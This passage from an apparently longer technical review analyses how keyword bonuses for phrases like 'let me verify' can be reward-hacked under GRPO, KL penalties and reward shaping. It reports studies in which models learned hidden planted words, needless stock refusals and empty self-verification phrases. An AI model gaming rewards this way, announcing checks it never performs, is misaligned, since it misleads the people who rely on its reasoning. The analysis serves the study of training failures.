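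Uniform groups are common on questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, eight independent rollouts will all be right about 66% of the time. At 90% accuracy, this falls to 43%, and at 50%, fewer than one group in a hundred is uniform. As a model improves on its training questions, more of its groups become uniformly correct, so the bonus can more often be the only source of reward differences within a group.

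Some recipes use dynamic sampling, which replaces groups that provide no learning signal. This would stop the bonus from steering training in groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, but only if the filter removes groups based on correctness. A filter that removes groups with equal total rewards would keep these groups whenever the bonus makes their rewards unequal.

### Does a cap below the accuracy reward prevent hacking?

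A common safeguard is to keep the bonus smaller than the reward for a right answer. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models with a reward of 1.0 for accuracy and up to 0.75 for format, with 0.375 for a closing "think" tag and 0.375 for text after the reasoning. They write that the 0.75 cap prevents reward hacking because it makes training prioritise correctness over following the template. Their format reward is for layout, not self-verification phrases, but the same arithmetic applies to a phrase bonus.

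In a mixed group, the cap keeps right answers ahead of wrong ones, though an unformatted right answer leads a formatted wrong one only slightly. If half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones have full formatting, the rewards are 1.75 for formatted right answers, 1.0 for unformatted right answers, 0.75 for formatted wrong answers and 0 for unformatted wrong answers. With division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.40, +0.20, −0.20 and −1.40.

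A wrong answer can have a positive advantage even when every right answer earns a higher reward than every wrong one. Suppose one of the eight answers is right but unformatted, one is wrong but formatted, and six are wrong and unformatted. The right answer has an advantage of +2.03 and the formatted wrong one has +1.38, so training makes both more probable.

The cap also applies only to the bonuses. The same reward subtracts 0.3 for missing or unclosed tags, 0.5 for excessive repetition and 0.75 for inventing a user's turn. A right answer with an unclosed tag could lose both format bonuses and incur the 0.3 penalty, leaving it with 0.7, less than the 0.75 that a fully formatted wrong answer earns.

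The cap doesn't change the ranking within uniform groups, because their answers don't differ in correctness. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the cap doesn't change the size of the advantages either. Two fully formatted answers among eight would each get an advantage of +1.73 whether the format reward was 0.75 or 0.075.

Kazakov and Javat's runs probably avoided this amplification. Their paper prints the formula with the division, but its training settings list reward scaling as "False" and say the runs used raw scores. In TRL, the software library they used, this setting turns off division by the standard deviation, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. The two formatted answers would then have advantages of +0.56 and the other six −0.19. The model would still learn only format from this group, but the size of the bonus would affect the advantages. The paper compares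 methods of updating a model's weights under the same reward, so its results don't test whether the cap works.

### Dropping the division

Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. In the uniform group, a bonus of 0.1 produces advantages of +0.075 and −0.025. The phrase is worth 0.1 in both the uniform and mixed groups, while a right answer in the mixed group is worth 1.0. A bonus of 0.01 would have a tenth of the effect in both groups.

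Liu and colleagues proposed this change for a different reason in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, as part of a method called Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, because their rewards vary little. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also treats this division as the important difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

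The change doesn't seem to lower accuracy much when correctness is the main reward. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared versions of GRPO on grade-school word problems, using a model with about 1 billion parameters. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and standard GRPO scored 52.6% in one, but differences this small could be due to chance.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found a clearer benefit from removing the division when the reward was a noisy score from a learned model. Removing it improved both the quality and the diversity of the language model's writing, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. Division can magnify very small reward differences, including pure noise, until they are about as large as any others. A detector for "let me verify" has no random noise, but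 in a uniform group, division likewise magnifies the small difference created by the bonus, which may have nothing to do with quality.

A compromise, which Hugging Face also describes, is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In a batch split equally between the all-right group and the mixed group above, the phrase would change an advantage by about 0.23 in both groups, a tenth of its effect in the all-right group under standard GRPO.

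Dropping the division can also stop a model from learning a format that its designer needs. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With standard GRPO, 76.3% of the trained model's outputs had the correct format, but without the division none did. The paper attributes this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the division amplifies the smaller format reward in groups whose outputs tie on correctness, and removing it removes that boost.

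### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues prefer another solution, GDPO, which calculates an advantage for each reward separately, adds the advantages, and then rescales the totals across the batch. It is meant to preserve differences that GRPO loses by adding the rewards first.

They illustrate the loss with two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first rollout earns neither reward, GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. When the second earns both, GDPO doubles the advantages to −1.41 and +1.41, so earning both rewards produces a stronger signal than earning one.

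For a keyword reward, this can make the problem worse. In the mixed group of eight, GDPO gives every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1 for correctness. It also gives +1 for having the phrase and −1 for lacking it, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. With equal weights, the totals are:

- right with the phrase, +2;
- right without the phrase, 0;
- wrong with the phrase, 0;
- wrong without the phrase, −2.

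A wrong answer with the phrase therefore ties with a right answer without it. The batch step applies the same rescaling to every rollout, so it preserves the tie. If only one of the eight rollouts contains the phrase and its answer is wrong, its total is −1 + 2.65 = +1.65, while the total for a right answer without the phrase is +1 − 0.38 = +0.62.

GDPO lets a designer avoid this by applying a weight after the separate normalisation. The table shows how much the phrase and correctness change an advantage under each method, with GDPO's figures taken before the batch step.

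| Method, with a bonus of 0.1 | Phrase, uniform group | Phrase, mixed group | Correctness, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.31 | 0.20 | 1.99 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 2.31 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GDPO, phrase weighted at 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

With a weight of 0.1 on the phrase reward, GDPO limits the phrase's influence in uniform groups much better than standard GRPO does. This limit is lost if the designer instead sets the phrase reward itself to 0.1 and leaves the weights equal.

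Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on goals they actually wanted the models to meet, and it usually did better than GRPO. On tool calling, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of outputs correctly, up from 76.3% with GRPO. On mathematics, they rewarded a distilled DeepSeek model of the same size for right answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. It scored 29.4% on AIME with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO.

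Other teams have had mixed results. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images, using separate rewards for correctness, coverage and style. The model scored 52.0 on a measure of caption correctness and completeness with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, but only 38.0 with ordinary GRPO, below the untrained model's 43.3. In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other on average for three of four model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. None of these experiments used a keyword reward. With that kind of reward, a method that optimises the bonus more effectively may just produce more empty checks.

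The GDPO experiments also show that lowering a reward's weight may not help much when the reward is easy to earn. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell at first. In a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the length reward's weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Writing "let me verify" is probably easier than solving a problem in fewer tokens, so a keyword reward could be even less sensitive to its weight.

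### When does writing the phrase pay?

Advantages determine the direction of the next update, but they don't show which behaviour would earn the most reward in the long run. With 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for the phrase, a policy's average reward is

accuracy + 0.1 × (share of answers with the phrase).

With a bonus of 0.1, always writing the phrase instead of never writing it changes the average reward by 0.1 − *c*, where *c* is the resulting drop in accuracy. This raises the average reward as long as accuracy drops by less than 10 percentage points. With a bonus of 0.01, the limit is 1 percentage point.

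A smaller bonus therefore limits how much accuracy the best policy would give up for the phrase. It doesn't discourage the model from writing the phrase without checking anything, because a few extra words probably reduce accuracy very little and so increase the total reward at nearly any bonus size. The bonus also adds no incentive to do the check, because the outcome reward already rewards any accuracy that checking adds.

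Dividing by the standard deviation can move the break-even point. For example, a model might always answer the easy half of its training questions correctly, while writing the phrase lowers its accuracy on the harder half from 50% to 20%. Overall accuracy then falls by 15 percentage points, and the average reward falls by 0.05 even with the bonus.

GRPO can reinforce a phrase even when the phrase reduces the average reward. If half of the rollouts in a large group contain the phrase, it raises their advantage by 2.0 on the easy questions, where the standard deviation of the rewards is only 0.05, and lowers it by about 0.43 on the harder ones. The average effect is +0.78, so training favours the phrase. A model that could distinguish the two kinds of question might learn to write the phrase only on the easy ones.

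*AlphaBet* (2026) reports a related distortion after training GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events with scoring rules that should make honest probabilities the best strategy. Dividing by the group's standard deviation made the model's probabilities too extreme, and they got worse as training went on. The model's top-ranked outcome was still correct about as often as it was without the division.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

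Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and its risks are much older than language models. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that earns extra reward for reaching the ball and learns to touch it over and over without ever trying to score.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. A designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state the system can be in. In its simplest form, the extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is

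Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Ng and colleagues proved that such an addition leaves the best policy unchanged. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other addition may change the best policy, except one that only rescales the original reward.

To apply this to "let me verify", we can treat each partly written answer as a state and set Φ to 0.1 for an unfinished answer that contains the phrase, and to 0 for all other answers, including finished ones. The model gains 0.1 when it writes the phrase and loses 0.1 when it finishes, so the total is zero. With an ordinary keyword reward, the model keeps the 0.1, which is why the reward can change the best policy.

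Potential-based shaping can speed up learning in algorithms that reward individual steps. GRPO, in the form described here, uses one total reward for the whole answer, so the gain and loss cancel in that total. A potential-based bonus would therefore be harmless, but it wouldn't encourage the phrase.

### The penalty for drifting from the original model

Many recipes subtract a penalty when the trained model moves away from the model it started as. They maximise

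average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two models' probabilities move apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the phrase doesn't affect accuracy, the best policy for this objective multiplies the original odds of writing it by e^(bonus/β).

Suppose the model originally writes "let me verify" in 1% of its answers and the bonus is 0.1. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes it in 2.7% of answers, and with β at 0.02, in about 60%. Gwak and Ritter set β to 0.001, as do Hugging Face's settings for reproducing DeepSeek-R1's training. At that value, the best policy writes the phrase in practically every answer, and even with a bonus of only 0.01 it would do so in 99.6%. In uniform groups, GRPO's division further weakens the penalty relative to the bonus, because it enlarges only the bonus's effect.

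Other recipes, including Kazakov and Javat's, omit the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain why this is often reasonable in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. When a learned model supplies the reward, the penalty keeps the text close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately. This protection is unnecessary when a rule compares the answer with the known solution, and removing the penalty saves memory and computation.

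A phrase detector is also a fixed rule, but its precision depends on when the model writes the phrase, so the original reason for the penalty still applies. A strong penalty would slow the spread of both empty and real checks. Adding a stock phrase may even require a smaller change to the model than learning to recompute its results.

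## How quickly does a model learn to produce a rewarded word?

A small bonus can steer training toward a phrase, but the advantage formula doesn't give how many steps this takes. The most direct measurements come from a company that secretly rewarded a small model for words unrelated to its task. A separate study tested keyword rewards, and a reward for one exact phrase, on larger models that read images.

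### A planted word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model with about 1 billion parameters. In most of them, the model wrote a short text under visible rules. One prompt asked for a response about the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences, all in lower case and without commas, with "energy" appearing at least twice. A program checked the rules and returned a visible reward. Any text that contained a planted word, usually "silver", also earned a hidden reward that no prompt mentioned. The training signal was

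combined reward = (1 − *w*) × visible reward + *w* × hidden reward,

where *w* is the weight on the hidden reward. The post doesn't give its value. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128, and the researchers recorded the step at which half of the outputs contained the word.

The results are easy to interpret because "silver" doesn't improve a text about exercise. If the word becomes common, the hidden reward is almost certainly the cause.

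Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in this work. It launched its training platform, Lab, two weeks before publishing the post, and it uses the post to invite readers to run their own experiments there. It also released the test environment and reports that a run costs $0.64 and takes 30 minutes, so other researchers can check the results cheaply.

### Rare words take longer

To study the base rate, the researchers removed the rules, asked the model for a story about an ancient forest, and rewarded a different word in each run.

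| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

The model needed no training steps to learn "whisper" because most stories already contained it. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows a hack but doesn't prevent it. That holds only for words the model sometimes writes, since a word that never appears in a rollout can't earn a reward.

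In the table, the relationship appears to steepen below a base rate of about 1%, although the post describes it as flattening there. Each halving of the base rate added about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", but a single halving added more than 55 between "copper" and "Tuesday".

A theoretical paper on faulty verifiers helps explain this. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied how hacks spread among the answers that a verifier accepts. If *q* is the share of hacks and *z* is its log odds, log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), then

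d*q*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *q*) × d*z*/d*t*.

This equation holds for any share, including the share of stories that contain "Tuesday". If the log odds rise steadily, the share follows an S-shaped curve, and it grows about 156 times faster at 50% than at 0.16%.

The log odds may also rise more slowly while a hack is rare. In Moya and colleagues' model, one of the two forces on *z* strengthens as *q* grows, because common hacks contribute more to the update. The planted words fit this pattern. "Forgotten" and "midnight" both took about 4.4 steps per unit of log odds. At that pace, "ocean" would have needed 24 steps, "copper" 25 and "Tuesday" 28, but all three took much longer.

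Sampling adds to the delay. At a base rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" appears in fewer than one in five batches of 128 stories, so the hidden reward is zero for every story in most of the early steps. "Midnight" appears in about two stories per batch from the start.

The lowest base rates are uncertain, however. All six percentages are consistent with counts out of 640 stories (five batches). If that was the sample, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three, so their true order could be different.

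Base rate is also a poor guide to learning speed when the models differ. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used the same 50% mark in 325 training runs on programming problems with a loophole in the tests. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. A model that exploited the loophole more often before training could take much longer to reach the mark than one that rarely did. This doesn't conflict with Prime Intellect's results, which compared words within one model and one prompt. Deng and colleagues also found that sampling more rollouts per question could make hacking emerge earlier, probably because a rare hack then turns up sooner.

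### When the visible task is too easy or too hard

Prime Intellect next kept the prompt and the hidden reward for "silver" the same and changed how the program scored the visible rules.

| What the visible reward required | Visible reward during training | Steps until half contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Passing every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Passing the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
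| Passing any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest when the visible task was either out of the model's reach or already solved. The researchers attribute this to competition between the two rewards. When every rollout earns the same visible reward, as in the uniform groups of the previous section, only the planted word makes total rewards differ. The visible rules have more influence when rollouts earn different partial scores on them.

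This explanation doesn't account for every result. It predicts that a model will learn the rewarded word equally fast on an unreachable task and a solved one, but the word was learned 9 to 13 steps sooner on the unreachable task. "Silver" also spread sooner with all the rules than with seven, even though the visible reward improved more with all of them.

These gaps could be due to chance, because the post reports one number per condition, apparently from a single run. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times and compared the median onset of hacking in five of the runs with the median in the other five. The two medians differed by 23.5% on average, and single runs would vary more. If Prime Intellect's runs are similarly noisy, the difference between 47 and 51 steps is too small to be meaningful, but the difference between 38 and 77 is probably real.

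The programming runs provide some independent support for the idea of competition. When training started with easy problems and left the hard ones for later, hacking began earlier than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct solutions to the hard problems were too rare to compete with the hacks.

A rule that penalises a hack can speed it up. In another run, Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", so every text containing "silver" broke a visible rule. The model still adopted the word more readily. The ban also excluded many ordinary words, which made the visible reward harder to raise and left the hidden reward as the easier one to raise.

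Mathematics training often resembles the conditions in which "silver" spread fastest, because an outcome reward gives no partial credit.

### Variance at take-off

At first almost no outputs contained "silver", and the variance of the hidden reward within each group of rollouts was close to zero. The share of outputs containing the word then rose to about half over roughly 20 steps, and the variance rose with it. Once nearly every output contained the word, the variance fell back to zero. In every run where the model learned the hack, the variance peaked within two steps of the point where the share of outputs containing "silver" passed 50% and stayed above it.

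If a share *p* of the rollouts earns a reward that is either 0 or 1, the variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. This holds for any such reward, so the peak is little help in identifying the cause of the hack. It is also a late warning, since by then about half of the outputs contain the word.

### Changes in related words

Rewarding "Tuesday" also shifted the frequency of nine other words that Prime Intellect was tracking by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The researchers think the model switched from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a weekday fits more easily. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, because a forest story can easily include a copper key or copper-coloured leaves.

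If the model usually writes "let me verify" just before recomputing a result, rewarding the phrase could also make recomputation more common, much as "iron" rose with "Tuesday". If the phrase fits anywhere, as "copper" did, the model can add it without changing the rest of its reasoning.

### An instruction that backfired

Prime Intellect also tested whether a system message, which precedes the user's request, could prevent the hack. One message told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, without mentioning "silver". Another allowed it to optimise for any scoring patterns.

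| System message | Llama 1B, steps to take-off | Llama 3B, steps to take-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Avoid metals and metallic colours | 41 | 53 |
| Any scoring pattern allowed | 51 | Not within 100 |

Both models learned the hack soonest when instructed to avoid metals. The researchers suggest that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely and that small models handle "do not" poorly. Counting "silver" in the untrained models' outputs with and without the instruction would test whether it raised the word's base rate.

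The permissive message had opposite effects in the two models, which suggests that the effects were partly due to chance. The post also concludes that the larger model hacked more slowly, but the difference was only two steps when there was no system message.

### Keyword rewards in models that read images

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In the main task, the model saw an image and a question, and had to answer if the question was harmless or refuse if it was risky. The researchers used GRPO to compare three rewards.

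R1 used a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and a label for whether the question was risky. On risky questions, the model gained 3 points for refusing and lost 3 for answering. On harmless questions, it gained 1.5 points for answering and lost 1.5 for refusing. This reward ignores whether the answer is correct, so it isn't an outcome reward as defined here, although the paper calls it "outcome-only".

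R2 gave the refusal score less weight and added a bonus for using the same words as a reference answer. The bonus is 3√*c*, where *c* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, so a response that contains a quarter of the words earns half the maximum bonus.

R3 kept all of this and added a bonus for naming things in the image that were on a prepared list, which averaged 19 items. It also penalised content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

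A much larger model then judged each response. It counted needless refusals, stock phrases and answers that ignored the question as reward hacking. The table gives the share of responses judged to be hacking on clearly harmless or clearly risky questions.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: refusal phrases and risk label | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| R2: adds words from the reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
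| R3: adds words for things in the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

R1 made many responses worse. Even at 32 billion parameters, the judge scored 54.9% of responses below those from the same model before reinforcement learning. With R2, the average response improved at every size, but 26.4% of responses were still worse at 32 billion parameters.

In several settings, hacking was more common among responses that had gained reward during training than among responses overall. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that training created new failures rather than only preserving old ones.

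The improvement from R1 to R2 shows that word matching can be part of a better reward, although the change in the refusal score may explain some of the gain. Unlike a fixed list of checking phrases, R2 rewards different words for different questions, so no single stock phrase can earn the full bonus.

R3 was worse than R2 at every size. A response can name the objects in an image without using them to answer the question, just as it can announce a check without doing one. But the differences are small. With 320 test questions, the 2.2-point gap at 2 billion parameters is about seven responses. Any one of the four gaps could be due to chance, though all four favor R2.

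On a separate task about charts, the researchers had a large model judge whether each response was grounded in the image. Adding this check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers attribute the opposite result to the more reliable verifier, but the task changed too, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test with an extreme keyword reward. The exact phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points whatever the question, and most other responses lost 1 point. According to the paper's appendix, a response that contained "sorry" or "cannot" but not the full phrase earned 1 point, and long responses lost points. The point for an ordinary apology could therefore lead the model toward the exact phrase, even if it rarely wrote that phrase at first.

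The judge classed 48–53% of responses from models trained with GRPO as hacking. The rate was 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion.

The researchers suggest that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation does limit the update from a reward of 5, but DAPO normalises rewards the same way and did as badly as RLOO in the smallest model, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

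### From "silver" to "let me check"

The base rate and task difficulty should also affect how quickly a model learns checking phrases, because GRPO doesn't depend on what a rewarded word means. The step counts don't carry over, because they depend on the learning rate, the model and the weight on the hidden reward. Prime Intellect tested only models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps, and a run that long could give even a slow-starting phrase time to spread.

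Checking words don't always start from a higher base rate than the planted ones. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted "wait" in the outputs of many open models. The base versions of OLMo-3 and MiMo wrote it about five times per 1,000 tokens, while Qwen2.5, Mistral and most Qwen3 base models almost never did. Qwen2.5-32B didn't write it once in 800 answers, so the word may be as rare for that model as "Tuesday" was in the forest stories. Zhu and colleagues found reflection in 0.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses, which is close to the base rate of "ocean".

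Whether a keyword reward would have any effect therefore depends partly on the starting model. In OLMo-3, rewarding the presence of "wait" would change little, because most long answers already contain it, while rewarding each occurrence could raise the count immediately. In Qwen2.5, either reward would probably take a long time to have an effect.

Rewarding only correct answers rarely makes a model use "wait" often. Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement learning runs on models that hardly used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. They also taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write "wait" about 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of training for correct answers, the word had disappeared. None of these runs rewarded the word itself, so they don't show how quickly a model would learn to use it if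 it were rewarded.

Unlike "silver", a checking word can also change the reasoning that follows. Kou and colleagues inserted different words after correct steps in OLMo-3's solutions and had another model judge whether the continuation revised the step. The base model revised it 11.7% of the time after "Wait" and 5.0% after "Next".

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models reasoning that contained a deliberate mistake, followed by "Wait". When a model then reflected explicitly, it was about as accurate as when the prompt told it about the mistake, but "Wait" didn't help otherwise. A model might therefore write "let me check" more often partly because checking improves its answers, which makes a rise in that phrase harder to interpret than a rise in "silver".

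Models also differ in how often they actually check their work before training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Before training, Qwen-2.5-3B verified its work and backtracked much more often than Llama-3.2-3B. These behaviours became more common in Qwen as its performance improved, but stayed rare in Llama throughout training.

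This base rate affects what a keyword reward reinforces first. Suppose a model writes "let me check" in 1% of its answers and actually checks in only a tenth of those. Nine in ten of the first rollouts to earn the bonus will then contain no real check, so the early updates will mostly reinforce empty checks.

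## What happened when models were rewarded for reasoning words and structure?

A few teams have reported how accuracy changed after this kind of training, but only one clearly rewarded words that signal checking. The others rewarded the number of lines in the reasoning, a search agent's behaviour, or a kind of "reflection" that the paper doesn't define. Their results are evidence about rewarding surface features in general, and only indirectly about rewarding phrases like "let me verify".

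### A penalty for too few reflective words

*REA-RL* tries to make a reasoning model write less without making it careless. The model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, often keeps reflecting on easy problems after it has found the right answer. A common remedy is a length reward, which gives 1 to the shortest rollout in a group, 0 to the longest, and values in between to the rest. Here, the length reward also removed useful reflection. In one GSM8K example, the trained model wrote only 103 tokens of reasoning, made a mistake and never rechecked it.

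The researchers therefore added a reward based on the density of four cues: "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". It is

min(0, *D*/*D*₀.₂ − 1),

where *D* is the number of cues divided by the number of tokens in the response, and *D*₀.₂ is the density that separates the lowest fifth of the training data from the rest. Cues that occur close together count once, so "Wait, wait. Wait" earns no more than a single "wait".

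Suppose the threshold *D*₀.₂ is one cue per 200 tokens. A 1,000-token answer with two cues has 0.4 times that density and scores −0.6. An answer of that length scores −1 with no cues and 0 with five or more. The actual threshold was one cue per 225 tokens.

This reward works as a penalty for using too few cues. Going above the threshold earns nothing extra, so the reward doesn't encourage filling answers with "wait". But because the rule uses density, a short answer needs very few cues to satisfy it. At one cue per 225 tokens, a single "but" is enough for a 200-token answer.

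The penalty is large compared with the other rewards. An answer with no cues loses 1, as much as a right answer earns. The researchers also changed the length reward, which originally gave short wrong answers up to 0.5, so that it gives them nothing. Even with this change, a right answer that has no cues and is the longest in its group scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which ties with a wrong answer that has enough cues.

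Training skipped questions on which all four rollouts were wrong, so the cues never affected which of four wrong answers was reinforced. When all four were right, only length and cue density could make their rewards differ.

### What the cue reward added

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer. The last column compares answer length with that of the untrained model.

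| Rewards used in training | Average accuracy | Relative length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 80.39% | 100% |
| Correct answers | 81.24% | 102% |
| Correct answers, original length reward | 76.88% | 57% |
| Correct answers, revised length reward | 77.38% | 51% |
| Correct answers, original length reward, cues | 81.64% | 84% |
| Correct answers, revised length reward, cues | 82.13% | 72% |

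Revising the length reward raised accuracy by about 0.5 points, with or without the cue reward. Adding the cue reward raised it by about 4.8 points with either length reward. The cue reward therefore accounted for most of the increase from 76.88% to 82.13%.

It also made the answers much longer, which gives a second possible explanation. In the run with the original length reward and no cue reward, accuracy started to fall after about 1,000 steps, when answers had shrunk below 70% of their original length. The model trained with the cue reward and the revised length reward ended with answers at 72% of their original length. The cue reward may have helped mainly by keeping answers from shrinking too far, and stopping the other run earlier might have had a similar effect.

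Some evidence suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. *REA-RL* also tested two models that other teams had trained from the same starting point to write shorter answers. One scored 79.20% at 71% of the original length, and the other scored 80.48% at 76%. The model with the cue reward did better at about the same length, although differences in how the teams trained their models could also explain the gap.

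No run combined the cue reward with only the outcome reward, so the experiment tests whether rewarding cues can protect a model from a harmful length reward, but not whether it helps when there is no length reward. The best combination scored only 0.89 points higher than training with the outcome reward alone, and almost all of that gain came from AIME 2024. That test has 30 problems, and the researchers sampled eight answers to each, so the gain there is 131 correct answers out of 240 instead of 121. On the three easiest test sets, the combination scored slightly lower than training with the outcome reward alone.

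The researchers also varied the threshold while using the original length reward. Requiring one cue per 157 tokens lengthened the answers from 84% to 97% of the original length, and accuracy fell from 81.64% to 80.97%. They conclude that the reward works by discouraging answers without reflection, and that encouraging more reflection unconditionally doesn't help. If each extra cue had come with a useful check, accuracy should have risen with the threshold.

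### Cue density and accuracy

Cue counts and accuracy moved together on GSM8K but not on Gaokao 2023, a set of problems from the Chinese university entrance exam.

| Measure | Untrained | Original length reward | Revised length reward and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, tokens per cue | 105 | 814 | 142 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 91.7% | 86.0% | 92.7% |
| Gaokao, tokens per cue | 91 | 115 | 99 |
| Gaokao, accuracy | 81.8% | 72.2% | 81.8% |

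On GSM8K, the length reward almost eliminated the cues. Dividing the average answer length by the spacing between cues gives roughly 13 cues per answer for the untrained model, one for every two answers after training with the length reward, and six per answer after training with the cue reward. The model trained with the cue reward was slightly more accurate than the untrained one.

On Gaokao, the model trained with the length reward still wrote a cue every 115 tokens on average, about twice the density that the cue reward required. But its accuracy fell by almost 10 points, so a shortage of reflective words probably does not explain the loss. However, some answers may have had many cues and others none, and the cue reward would still penalise those with none.

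### Did the model still reflect after reaching an answer?

To look for reflection, the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model find where each response first stated an answer. They cut the reasoning there and made the trained model give its final answer immediately. This removed about 24% of the untrained model's tokens and 19% of the cue-reward model's. They interpret the 19% that still came after the first answer as proof that the model kept its ability to reflect.

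The 19% measures only how much the model writes after it first states an answer. Much of that text may only repeat earlier reasoning, as Chen and colleagues found with DeepSeek-R1. The change in accuracy when the text is cut is more informative. Accuracy fell from 82.13% to 81.49% for the model trained with cues and rose from 80.39% to 80.61% for the untrained model. The later text may have become a little more useful with training, but these differences are small. The researchers didn't report the same test for a model trained with only the length and outcome rewards, so we can't tell what the cue reward preserved.

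In another test, they cut the untrained model's reasoning at the first sentence that began with one of the four cue words, and its average accuracy fell to 38.74%. Cutting at the fifth such sentence gave 58.45%. Many of these sentences evidently came before the model had solved the problem, where "but" may introduce the next step and "wait" may change the approach. The detector gives these uses the same credit as a check of a finished result.

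### A reflection reward without a published formula

*GRPO and Reflection Reward for Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) added a reflection reward to the usual rewards for accuracy and format. Training with this combination raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 73.8%. Open R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, used only the accuracy and format rewards and scored 69.4%. The paper attributes the 4.4-point difference to the reflection reward.

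The paper calls this comparison an ablation, which normally means removing one part of a method and keeping everything else the same. But the two scores come from different teams, so other differences in training or testing could explain some or all of the gap. As one distilled model's results showed earlier, changing only the token limit can shift a score on this test by more than 20 points. The gap is only 22 questions, and if we treat the two scores as independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eight.

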